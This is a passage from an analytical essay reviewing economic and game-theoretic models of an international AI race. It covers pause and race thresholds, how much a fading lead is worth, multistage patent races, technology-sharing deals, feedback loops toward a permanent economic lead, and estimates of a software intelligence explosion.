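In the fourth world, **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races. It arises only when one state is ahead. If the leader has an advantage of 0.2, with W at 1 and noise at 0.1, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time when both pause and 38 per cent when it alone races. That increase justifies the risk for the laggard as long as C is below about 3.6. The leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning if it pauses while the laggard races, and it prefers this to a mutual race once C is above about 1.4. Subversion therefore occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. If W falls to 0.3, the laggard stops racing at a C of about 0.4,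 because second place is no longer so bad.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This offers some support for the model's prediction about laggards, although governments may not behave like participants in a laboratory game.

Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that such doubt favours a pause. The formula does not support this reading, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence however large σ is. Raising σ only brings their chances closer to even. To represent real doubt, one could multiply every payoff by the probability that superintelligence is possible and assume that both states get nothing otherwise. That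 would shrink the payoffs from racing and pausing in the same proportion and leave every threshold unchanged. Doubt would favour a pause only if racing also carried an expense, such as data centres, that a state paid whether or not superintelligence was possible. The model does show that luck in the contest favours a pause, which agrees with the earlier results on contest decisiveness.

### A pause in which nobody wins

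In the RAND game and Roussel's model, restraint by both sides means a slower and safer race, but one state still gets the AI. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a different comparison matters.

The essay answers a familiar argument that a treaty cannot work because the winner takes all. One writer it quotes, Hunter Ash, says that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, winning is as good as losing is bad, and the status quo is worth zero. Let winning be worth 1 and doom be worth −d, and let q be the probability of doom. The expected value for a state that builds alone is then (1 − q) − qd. This is below zero, the value of a mutual pause, when q is greater than 1 / (1 + d).

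If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a coordination game.

The loser's payoff does not appear in this formula. When neither side builds, there is no loser, so a state deciding whether to break the pause compares winning with the status quo. Fear of losing still matters because it raises the level of trust a state needs. If doom has a payoff of −19 and a 10 per cent chance of happening, a state should hold back when it is at least 47 per cent sure its rival will too, assuming losing has a payoff of −1. If losing has a payoff of −3, it needs to be at least 64 per cent sure. A smaller advantage for the winner would make a full halt less frightening to join, but the halt would still not hold if building alone looked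 like a good bet.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion even though they grant their opponents' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that states would still face a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game, because a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control and would undermine liberal democracy. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. A winner-take-all prize is therefore not enough to make the race a prisoner's dilemma. The racers must also believe that racing is safe enough for the prize to be worth the risk.

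### What a lead is worth if it fades

So far W has been a fixed number, but it depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Abraham and colleagues define A as a present value, the sum of all future benefits with later ones discounted, so the gap between A and B must include every year in which the winner is better off than the loser.

A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose the winner starts out 1 unit a year better off than the loser, and both discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If the advantage never fades, it is worth 1/0.05, or 20. If it halves every h years, it is worth

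1 / (0.05 + 0.693/h)

| Time for the advantage to halve | Present value |
|---|---|
| Never halves | 20 |
| 10 years | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 5.3 |
| 1 year | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 0.7 |

A permanent advantage is worth about 15 times as much as one that halves every year, even though the two are identical on the first day. The difference is larger for someone more patient. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the permanent advantage is worth 100 and the temporary one is worth 1.42.

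In the RAND example, A is 10 and B is 2. The gap of 8 could come from a permanent advantage of 0.4 a year. If that advantage halved every year instead, the gap would be about 0.54, and racing alone would gain 0.11 and cost 1. The game would remain a prisoner's dilemma only if the advantage took more than about 23 years to halve. That figure depends entirely on the example's made-up cost, but the example shows that a large advantage at the moment of victory need not mean a large W.

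This calculation's main weakness is that it assumes the advantage will certainly fade. If the winner had a 10 per cent chance of making its advantage permanent, the value of an advantage that otherwise halves every year would rise from 1.35 to 3.2, and most of that value would come from the small chance of permanence. Someone who expects rivals to catch up within a year can therefore still think the race matters a great deal. An advantage that grows is worth even more than a permanent one. At 3 per cent growth a year it is worth 50, and at 5 per cent or more the sum has no limit.

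The dispute is then largely about how likely a permanent advantage is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers, and that the benefits of winning may be lower than advocates of racing suppose. They add that cooperation can also keep an adversary from gaining such an advantage. Their doubts about the benefits lower the expected value of winning, but even a small chance of a permanent advantage still adds a lot to that value, so the argument for cooperation may be more useful for persuading a worried government.

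### When second place is better

B can also be greater than A, which economists call a second-mover advantage. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 7 to the country that follows. If development costs 5 and copying costs 1, the first country ends up with 5 and the second with 6.

If finishing second is better than finishing first, racing in the RAND game is a mistake whatever the rival does, because it makes a country more likely to finish first and may also bring disaster. Abraham and colleagues list such a second-mover advantage among the possibilities that would change their results. In their appendix, they suggest that restraint becomes the only stable outcome if the cautious side is also more likely to finish first. Their payoff table gives that outcome without this second condition. Adding it would undo the effect of the second-mover advantage, because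 a country that preferred to finish second would have a reason to speed up if going slowly made it more likely to finish first.

The game also guarantees that somebody will develop AGI, but if both sides preferred to be second, each would wait for the other. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) reviews economic models of such stand-offs. In one, by Hoppe (2000), firms decide when to adopt a technology that may prove unprofitable. When success is likely, they rush to be first. As it becomes less likely, the race turns into a waiting game, because a firm that waits can learn from the other's experience at no cost.

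A follower can learn from the leader's mistakes only if it survives them. When the first company to try a new drug design fails, its competitor learns from the failure and loses nothing. Tan's point about shared disasters is that waiting protects nobody if the first uncontrolled superintelligence harms everyone. A second-mover advantage is therefore more plausible for commercial AI, where failures are mostly local, than for the systems that worry Tan.

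In *The smart second mover* (2025), Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo make the commercial case for Europe to move second. They argue that investing in computing power or foundation models is a bet on only two of many possible futures, since most of the value may go to hardware makers or to firms that use AI. They also doubt that Europe could catch up, with energy costs two to three times those in the United States. This is good advice for a region that would probably lose the race. It does not follow that the United States or China would be better off in second place, because a country with a real chance of winning gives up more by waiting.

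### After the first winner

The RAND game, Tan's model and Roussel's all end when one side succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would affect the danger and each side's choices.

Letting the follower continue makes the prize smaller if the follower catches up, and it can also add to the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind, advances through its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader, and continues after the leader arrives. The follower brings its own risk of disaster, which depends on what it has learned about safety.

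Restraint can be more attractive if the loser's AI could also cause doom. The essay's model assigns doom a payoff of −19 and a 10 per cent chance, and finishing second a loss of 1. If only the winner's AI can cause doom, a state facing a racing rival expects −2.8 from holding back and −1.9 from racing, so it races. If each system carries an independent 10 per cent risk, racing adds a second chance of doom and its expected payoff falls to −3.6. Holding back, still at −2.8, is then the better choice. The essay's author makes this point in a reply to a reader.

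Emery-Xu and colleagues found that counting the loser's safety makes a race more dangerous, but in their model both states always build. In the essay's model, a state can remove one of the two risks by not building. Which result applies to AI depends on whether states can really choose not to build or can only choose how carefully to do it.

Fudenberg and Koh test the one-winner assumption in a more basic way, by modeling a race with no finish line. Their two papers are about firms, but they suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms earn continuing profits that rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, and a firm that stops cannot restart. When the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does, but when it is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. The coordination problem can therefore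 arise without a single prize. However, if each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a short delay, each would rather stop second, and if the delay is too long, both may race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than firms can go at full speed, which is 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster ahead of safety is a constant λ, there are three cases:

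- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level will not pace themselves indefinitely;
- if λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing is not.

When g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The three cases they separate resemble Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, so the same pattern appears even without a winner.

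Reducing rivalry has a different effect. When β falls from 1 to 0.2, a rival's progress does much less harm, and the lower boundary rises to 0.9 while the upper one stays at 1. At a disaster rate of 0.7, the firms could have kept pace with safety when they were strong rivals, but now they will only race. Because they have less to fear from each other, they profit more from advancing together, and both prefer the faster, more dangerous path.

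This cannot happen in the RAND game, where AGI is worth no more if it arrives sooner, so accelerating together brings only the cost c. But a state that wants new medicines or faster growth early has a reason to hurry whatever its rival does. Diffusion weakens the fear of coming second but does not remove this reason to hurry.

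## Races with many rounds

In a one-shot contest, each side chooses its effort only once. Real technology races usually take years, and a state that falls behind can speed up, gamble, offer a deal or give up. Its choice depends largely on whether it still has a chance of taking the lead.

### A one-day head start

Economists first worked this out for firms racing for a patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), begin with a race in which overtaking is impossible. Two firms do research at the same fixed pace, so the one that started first always has more experience and a better chance of making the discovery next. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both. Each firm sees whether the other is still racing, and a firm that stops cannot return.

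Under these conditions the follower gives up at once, however small the lead. An invented example shows why. Research costs 1 a month and the patent is worth 30. The first 12 months are preparation, with no chance of success. After that, the discovery takes 10 months on average if one firm is searching, and 5 if two are. A firm on its own expects to make 30 − 22 = 8. If two firms start together and both stay to the end, each expects half the prize minus 17 months of costs, or 15 − 17 = −2.

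Now suppose one firm starts a day before the other.

- After about two months, the leader has so much of the work behind it that it would break even from then on even if its rival stayed. Nothing the follower does can now make it quit.
- The follower, still a day behind, would expect to lose another 0.1 by continuing, so it quits.
- Both firms can work this out in advance. The follower would be paying for two months of research only to drop out, so it never starts.

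The follower would win 49.8 per cent of the time if both firms stayed in the race, but it gives up because it can never become the favourite.

### Two ways back into the race

Luck can let a follower overtake. Suppose that instead of 12 months of preparation, each firm needs a preliminary breakthrough that arrives at random, after 12 months on average, and that its chance of making the breakthrough does not depend on how long it has been trying. A firm on its own still expects a profit of 8, but a one-day head start is now almost worthless. The first firm to make the breakthrough reaches a second stage that is worth 20 to it if its rival leaves. The rival does leave, because it would expect to lose about 0.9 by continuing. Before the breakthrough, each firm has an even chance of winning that 20 and expects to spend 6 trying, so both compete.

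Secrecy is the other way a firm that has fallen behind can get back into the race. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms move in rounds and see each other's moves only after the round ends. In each round, a firm can stand still, walk one step or sprint two, and sprinting costs more than twice as much as walking. The table applies the model's formulas to a prize of 20, a cost of 1 for walking and 3 for sprinting, and a leader with four steps to go.

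| Gap | Follower | Leader | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sprints | Sprints | 4 each |
| One step | Quits 11 times in 12, otherwise sprints | Walks 3 times in 4, otherwise sprints | Leader 14.9, follower 0 |
| Two steps | Quits | Walks | Leader 16, follower 0 |

A follower one step behind can draw level only by sprinting while the leader walks, so the leader has to sprint sometimes to deter it. A follower two steps behind would still be one step behind after doing this, and that position is worth nothing, so it quits and the leader slows to a walk. Level rivals spend 12 between them and finish in two rounds, while an unchallenged leader spends 4 over four rounds.

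A bigger prize makes level rivals sprint over a longer distance, but it does not make a follower two steps behind compete. So a large winner's advantage, W, is not enough to keep a distant rival in the race. Faster information also discourages followers. If firms see each other's moves twice as often, a follower competes only when within half a step, and as the delay approaches zero, a tiny lead is again enough to end the race.

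Real followers do not always give up when models with several stages predict they will. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of the company Celera Genomics, which entered the race to sequence the human genome as the underdog and, in Doraszelski's account, beat the public Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000.

### Effort when rivals are level

Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), studied races in which chance affects every step. In one version, the first side to win a set number of battles takes the prize. In the other, a tug-of-war, a side wins by getting far enough ahead of its rival. Their work is associated with the pattern that both sides try hardest when they are level, and that the leader works harder than the follower once a gap opens. The economist Rasmusen finds the same pattern in a model of rivalry between innovators. In a laboratory experiment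 reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), average effort was also highest when players were tied.

The follower's loss of motivation is known as the discouragement effect. It also reduces the leader's effort, because the leader can win easily once the follower is barely trying.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004), however, models two firms that innovate repeatedly with no finish line, and finds that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to make its lead last, and also when it is behind and at risk of staying there for good. In *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023), the leader's research effort rises with its lead and the laggard's falls, unless the laggard can imitate immediately.

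Even without a final prize, firms that are level also have a reason to innovate, because moving ahead lets them escape competition with each other. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) includes this incentive in a model of economic growth where a laggard must catch up before it can take the lead. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10 and a firm one step behind earns nothing. Moving ahead is worth an extra 6 if competition between level firms is mild and each earns 4, but an extra 9 if competition is fierce and each earns 1. Fierce competition also discourages the laggard, because drawing level brings it only 1 instead of 4. In the model, the incentive to escape competition almost always outweighs this discouragement, so more competition means faster growth.

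They find that a little imitation speeds up growth because it brings firms level more often, and level firms innovate hardest. But too much slows growth, because firms gain little from getting ahead if rivals can copy them at once. In *Vertical Differentiation Product Innovation Dynamic Competition*, one possible outcome is that only one firm innovates, and the firm that stays behind can end up better off.

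Faster innovation, which economists usually welcome, may be harmful in a race for a dangerous technology. If states behave like these firms, moderately easy copying could make them race harder because it repeatedly brings them level, even though it lowers the value of each lead. Only very easy copying would clearly make them race less.

### When a state falls behind

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) applied the multistage race to states developing weapons, where a state's research effort depends on its position relative to its rival. A firm that drops out of a patent race saves its money and can go into another business, but a state that drops out still has to live with the winner. Gelder (2014), as described in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found that a player who falls behind may try much harder than the leader if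 losing carries a severe penalty.

A desperate follower may also gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which players can make steady progress or try something risky. The follower drops out if the leader gets far enough ahead, but before dropping out it takes the risky option, even if the returns are poor. If the risky option is moderately good, the leader takes it too when the follower is close to giving up.

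Gambles like these are much more worrying if a failure harms everyone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a laggard would deploy a technology it does not yet understand. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each round they can wait or deploy. More knowledge lets a state deploy a more powerful version, or the same version more safely. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. The value e is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1.

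In a simplified version of the laggard's choice, the leader is almost sure to win if the laggard waits, so waiting is worth −e. The laggard can instead deploy a crude version that has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If neither happens, the leader wins. Deploying is then worth −0.1 − 0.7e, which is better than waiting if e is above one third. If the crude version had only a 2 per cent chance of winning, e would have to be above 0.83 for deploying to be better.

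Whether a close race is safer depends on enmity between the states and on how capable the laggard's technology already is. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up. Both states then deploy, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys while still behind. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk. In one numerical example, the chance of disaster per attempt falls from 11 to 1 per cent. A capable and hostile laggard can also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

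In the model, a small advance in safety research can raise the overall danger by making a technology just safe enough to use. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states can hold back while one is ahead if deploying their most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy at full power immediately.

In this model, knowledge arrives at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so a laggard never saves money by giving up. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the race would be quite different if laggards could give up. They expect effort and corner-cutting to peak around the point where the laggard is about to quit, which is also where the gambles happen in *Hail Mary Pass*.

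### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader that fears what a laggard might do could offer to share some of its technology if the laggard stops trying to get ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

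In the model, research costs money, sometimes produces an advance, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each advance has some chance of turning out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant, and the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets tested technology for free, and both suffer fewer accidents.

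The deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the results are as follows:

- When the laggard is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning.
- When it is two behind, both accept the deal.
- When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share, because it will probably win anyway.

In that example, a state loses 4 in every round after its rival's breakthrough. If it lost only 1 per round, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation possible. The ordinary advances must also be moderately valuable. If they are worth very little, a distant laggard stops racing without being offered anything, and if they are worth too much, no deal can prevent a race.

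Paying the laggard to stay out sometimes fails where sharing knowledge would work. As the leader pulls further ahead, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, until the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing before then. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible. Under some conditions, a knowledge-sharing deal survives even if the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries.

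Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union initially wanted only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, including several that US intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. This is good evidence that states will trade restraint for technology, but weaker evidence for a similar deal over AI, because the superpowers already had the bomb and were not sharing knowledge with a rival that might still build it first. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite also found that civilian nuclear assistance made states more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

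### Calm after a decisive lead, and racing without end

A race with many rounds can be more intense when leads are temporary than when they are decisive, though one might expect the opposite.

In the patent race with steps, the side with more experience is certain to win, and all competition ends once the gap reaches two steps. Deng and colleagues find something similar in a tug-of-war in which luck affects every battle. As a lead grows, the leader's chance of winning the contest approaches certainty even if the finish is still far away, because the side behind stops trying. The two sides' total effort stays well below the value of the prize, however large a lead the rules require for victory. Deng and colleagues attribute this to early wins counting as much as late ones.

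This calm depends on several assumptions. The laggard must be able to see that it is behind and have no good way to leap ahead. Giving up must save it something and leave it no worse off than racing and losing. The last assumption is the most doubtful for states that fear domination. Even if all of them hold, the calm comes only after a gap has opened. In the table above, a level firm expects 4 and a firm one step ahead expects 14.9, which is why level firms sprint. A decisive race may therefore be most dangerous early on, when neither side has a clear lead.

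Racing persists when leads do not last. Deng and colleagues compare the tug-of-war with a contest that goes to the first side to win a set number of battles in a row. In this contest, a single loss wipes out the whole lead, so the side that is behind always has a reason to keep fighting. As the required number of wins grows, the two sides' total effort approaches the full value of the prize, and on average they gain almost nothing from competing. The same happens if random shocks keep reopening the contest, as when smartphones ended Nokia's dominance in mobile phones. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort approaches the value of the prize only if whoever is ahead will almost certainly fall behind at some point before the end.

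These contests eventually end, but a race for a continuing benefit may not. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year to whoever leads, and the ratio formula with m at 1 determines who leads. If one contest settles the lead for the next ten years, each side spends 25 on it and then stops. If the lead is contested again every year, each side spends 2.5 a year. Total spending over the ten years is the same, but in the second race both sides are still spending in year ten and have no reason to stop then.

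Continuing rivalry matters most when each round carries some danger. A single race with a 30 per cent risk of disaster is safer than ten yearly races with a 5 per cent risk each, because the yearly risks compound to about 40 per cent. The yearly races would be safer than the single race if their lower stakes cut the risk to 3 per cent each, which compounds to about 26 per cent.

When leads are temporary, competitors also need a reason to keep racing. In Deng and colleagues' contests they compete for the final prize, and in the yearly race they compete for the 10 that the leader collects each year. Without either reward, neither side would try to regain the lead.

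## Feedback loops that could make an economic lead permanent

In a race with many rounds, a lead can vanish after one defeat, or it can last because the follower gives up. It can also grow because the leader is ahead. A country with better AI may earn more from it, spend the income on chips, and learn from wider use, which lets it improve its AI faster than a rival that works just as hard.

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when an economic lead would become permanent. Sytsma uses the title term for a lead that feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. The definition depends more on the direction of the gap than on its size, so a tenfold lead that is shrinking does not qualify, while a much smaller one may if it is growing and the follower can do nothing to stop it. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer side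 could turn its wealth into force.

### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

- technology (x), how productive each side's AI and other methods are;
- deployment (z), how much AI each side has at work in its economy;
- hardware (h), how many chips, data centres and power stations each side has to run it.

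Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of 0 means the sides are equal, 0.7 is a twofold lead, 2.3 a tenfold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead.

The leader starts with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which an outside push widens all three gaps. The push then fades, and from that point the gaps depend only on each other. In slightly simplified notation, their yearly rates of change are

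x′ = a·x + β·u

z′ = b·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h)

h′ = c·h + μ·(x + u)

Here u, the smaller of z and h, is the deployment gap that the hardware can support. The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, and it limits deployment when there are too few chips to run it.

The coefficients a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would change without the influence of the others. A negative rate means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up by copying, buying or building. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The other coefficients link the gaps: β is how much the developer learns from deployment, ρ is how much better technology encourages deployment, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + u. Slower investment delays the divergence in income but cannot stop a technology gap that is already self-reinforcing.

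### When a gap starts to grow by itself

A positive *a* is the most direct route to a permanent lead. It represents the loop in the dominance doctrine, in which better AI speeds up AI research, and it does not depend on the rest of the economy.

The other two routes work even if a is negative, which means that technology leaks to the follower. In the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience, which improve the AI, which leads to wider use. A deployment gap of 1 can support a technology gap of β/|a|, the size at which learning just replaces what leaks away. That technology gap can support a deployment gap ρ/|b| times as large as itself. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies the gap by

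βρ / (a·b)

and the gap grows if this is above 1.

The last feedback loop works through hardware. If chips limit the leader's deployment, it can use its extra income to buy more of them, run more AI, learn more and earn more. Each pass through this loop multiplies the gap by βμ / (a·(c + μ)). A chip shortage can then protect the leader, because the poorer follower cannot buy more chips as quickly.

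Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes, sets of parameters that each represent one view of how AI will develop. Leads fade quickly in both the "scaling wall" and the "development flywheel", but the loops are weak in the first and strong in the second, where β and ρ are both 0.9. When a and b are equal, as they are in every row below, the gap's long-run growth rate with plenty of hardware is a + √(βρ). For the scaling wall this is −0.25 + √(0.05 × 0.1), or about −0.18. The table covers both hardware conditions and assumes that investment responds quickly.

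| Archetype | Loop multiplier, ample hardware | Yearly growth of gap | Loop multiplier, scarce hardware | Yearly growth of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.08 | −18% | 0.01 | −22% |
| Stable gap | 3.6 | +13% | 0.67 | −2% |
| Development flywheel | 20 | +70% | 4.5 | +15% |

Because the gaps are logarithms, these rates have large effects on the ratio between the two economies. If the gap shrinks by 18 per cent a year, a tenfold lead falls to about threefold in four years and to a lead of 7 per cent in twenty. If it grew by 70 per cent a year, a twofold lead would become hundredfold in less than three years. However, hardware soon limits the feedback loop, and at the slower rate of 15 per cent the same increase takes about 12 years.

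The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware is scarce. With enough chips, its feedback loop would widen the gap by 13 per cent a year. Scarcity makes the gap shrink instead, but so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. This decline also depends on how much the leader reinvests, and the gap would start growing again if μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065.

### Results of the simulations

Most of these parameters have never been measured, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The table shows the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

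| Head start | Investment | Gap closes in the long run | Income gap reaches hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |

In the remaining runs, the gap grows but stays below a hundredfold. A longer head start hardly changes how often the two sides converge, but it makes an extreme gap more likely within 20 years.

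To go from parity to a hundredfold lead in income, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year for two decades. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire income.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached this level, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive a. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel drove only 2. The flywheel's condition is easy to meet, holding for 83 per cent of possible draws of β and ρ when a and b are both −0.2, for example. But deployment usually reaches the hardware limit long before the gap becomes extreme. A typical run takes about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

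Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that acts only once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The next table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
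|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works much better against the slower loops because it cuts several of their links. Even strong denial succeeds against self-reinforcing technology only about a quarter of the time when it starts early, and less often when it starts later. These figures may overstate the follower's chances, since a country with a fifth of its rival's income might not control enough of the supply chain to deny the rival anything.

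### How much rests on one parameter

Sytsma sampled the parameter *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five in eight draws are positive. Within the sampled ranges, any positive *a* makes the gap grow, whatever the other parameters are. The choice of range for *a* therefore guarantees that more than 60 per cent of the runs diverge.

In the other three eighths of the runs, where technology gaps fade if left alone, more than half converge. Only 82 of these roughly 1,500 runs, about 5 per cent, reach a hundredfold gap, compared with almost 80 per cent of the runs with a positive a. The simulations are good evidence that self-reinforcing technology would be decisive if it existed and nothing checked it. They provide almost no evidence about how likely those conditions are, and Sytsma does not present the simulations as forecasts.

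The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma starts from this estimate and supposes that automated research would make the growth four times as fast, adding 4.2 a year. If half of that addition matters for the wider economy, and a quarter of that half remains as an advantage after rivals copy the leader, the leader gains 0.53 a year.

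This is the speed at which a leader pulls away while it alone has automated research. But the model multiplies a by the existing gap, so a leader that is further ahead also pulls away faster. Starting from a technology gap of 0.5, or about 1.65-fold, a steady gain of 0.5 a year produces a 20-fold gap after five years, while compounding at 0.5 a year produces a gap of about 440-fold. The steady gain would also end once the follower automated its own research. The calculation fits the temporary outside push better than it fits a.

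Divergence can also be mild. In the runs that diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. That is hardly dominance, though the gap would still be growing.

In the model, gaps can grow without limit because the strength of catch-up never changes. Sytsma notes that a follower might catch up faster when it is further behind, in which case runaway growth would end at a very large but finite gap. The size of that gap depends on how much catch-up strengthens as the gap widens, which is another unmeasured number. For example, if a technology gap feeds itself at a rate of 0.1 a year and catch-up strengthens by 0.05 for each unit of the gap, growth stops at a gap of 2, or about sevenfold. If catch-up strengthens by only 0.02 per unit, growth stops at a gap of 5, or about 150-fold.

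### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for a positive *a* rests mainly on the software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and keeps improving its own software. Eth and Davidson argue that this cycle could produce extremely fast progress even without more chips.

Diminishing returns work against this feedback loop, because the easiest improvements come first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of research makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much research but has 2.3 times the workforce, so it takes less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10 and 9 months. If r is 0.8, the next two take about 14 and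 16 months.

The value of r also affects the gap between rivals. If a follower has as many chips as the leader, starts six months later and copies nothing, its delay is at first worth about half a doubling of research. With r at 1.2, that makes the leader's AI about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. After five doublings, each doubling takes six months, and the same delay makes the leader's AI 2.3 times as efficient. With r at 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks over the same five doublings, from about 1.3-fold to 1.15-fold. A lead in software therefore grows on its own only if r is far enough above 1 to outweigh whatever the follower copies.

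Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates of 0.83 for computer chess research, about 1.2 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, then argues that a single number is not enough. AI must become able to do more research tasks and also become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. If it only becomes cheaper, people remain the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, however little it cost to run. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

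Each condition has its own return, which must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the ability to do more tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a period when people still did most of the research. The main disagreement is over how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Depending on the method, estimates range from about 9 per cent to more than 200 per cent a year.

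The model leaves out the possibility that AI could become better than the best human researchers at choosing which ideas to pursue. This would make an explosion more likely. It also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent one.

Even a software intelligence explosion would not necessarily make a lead permanent. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes effective limits on how far software can improve. If a leader reaches those limits, a follower that is still improving can close the gap.

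### More researchers, the same chips

Automated researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. A laboratory that gains a million of them but no additional chips may only end up with a longer queue for experiments.

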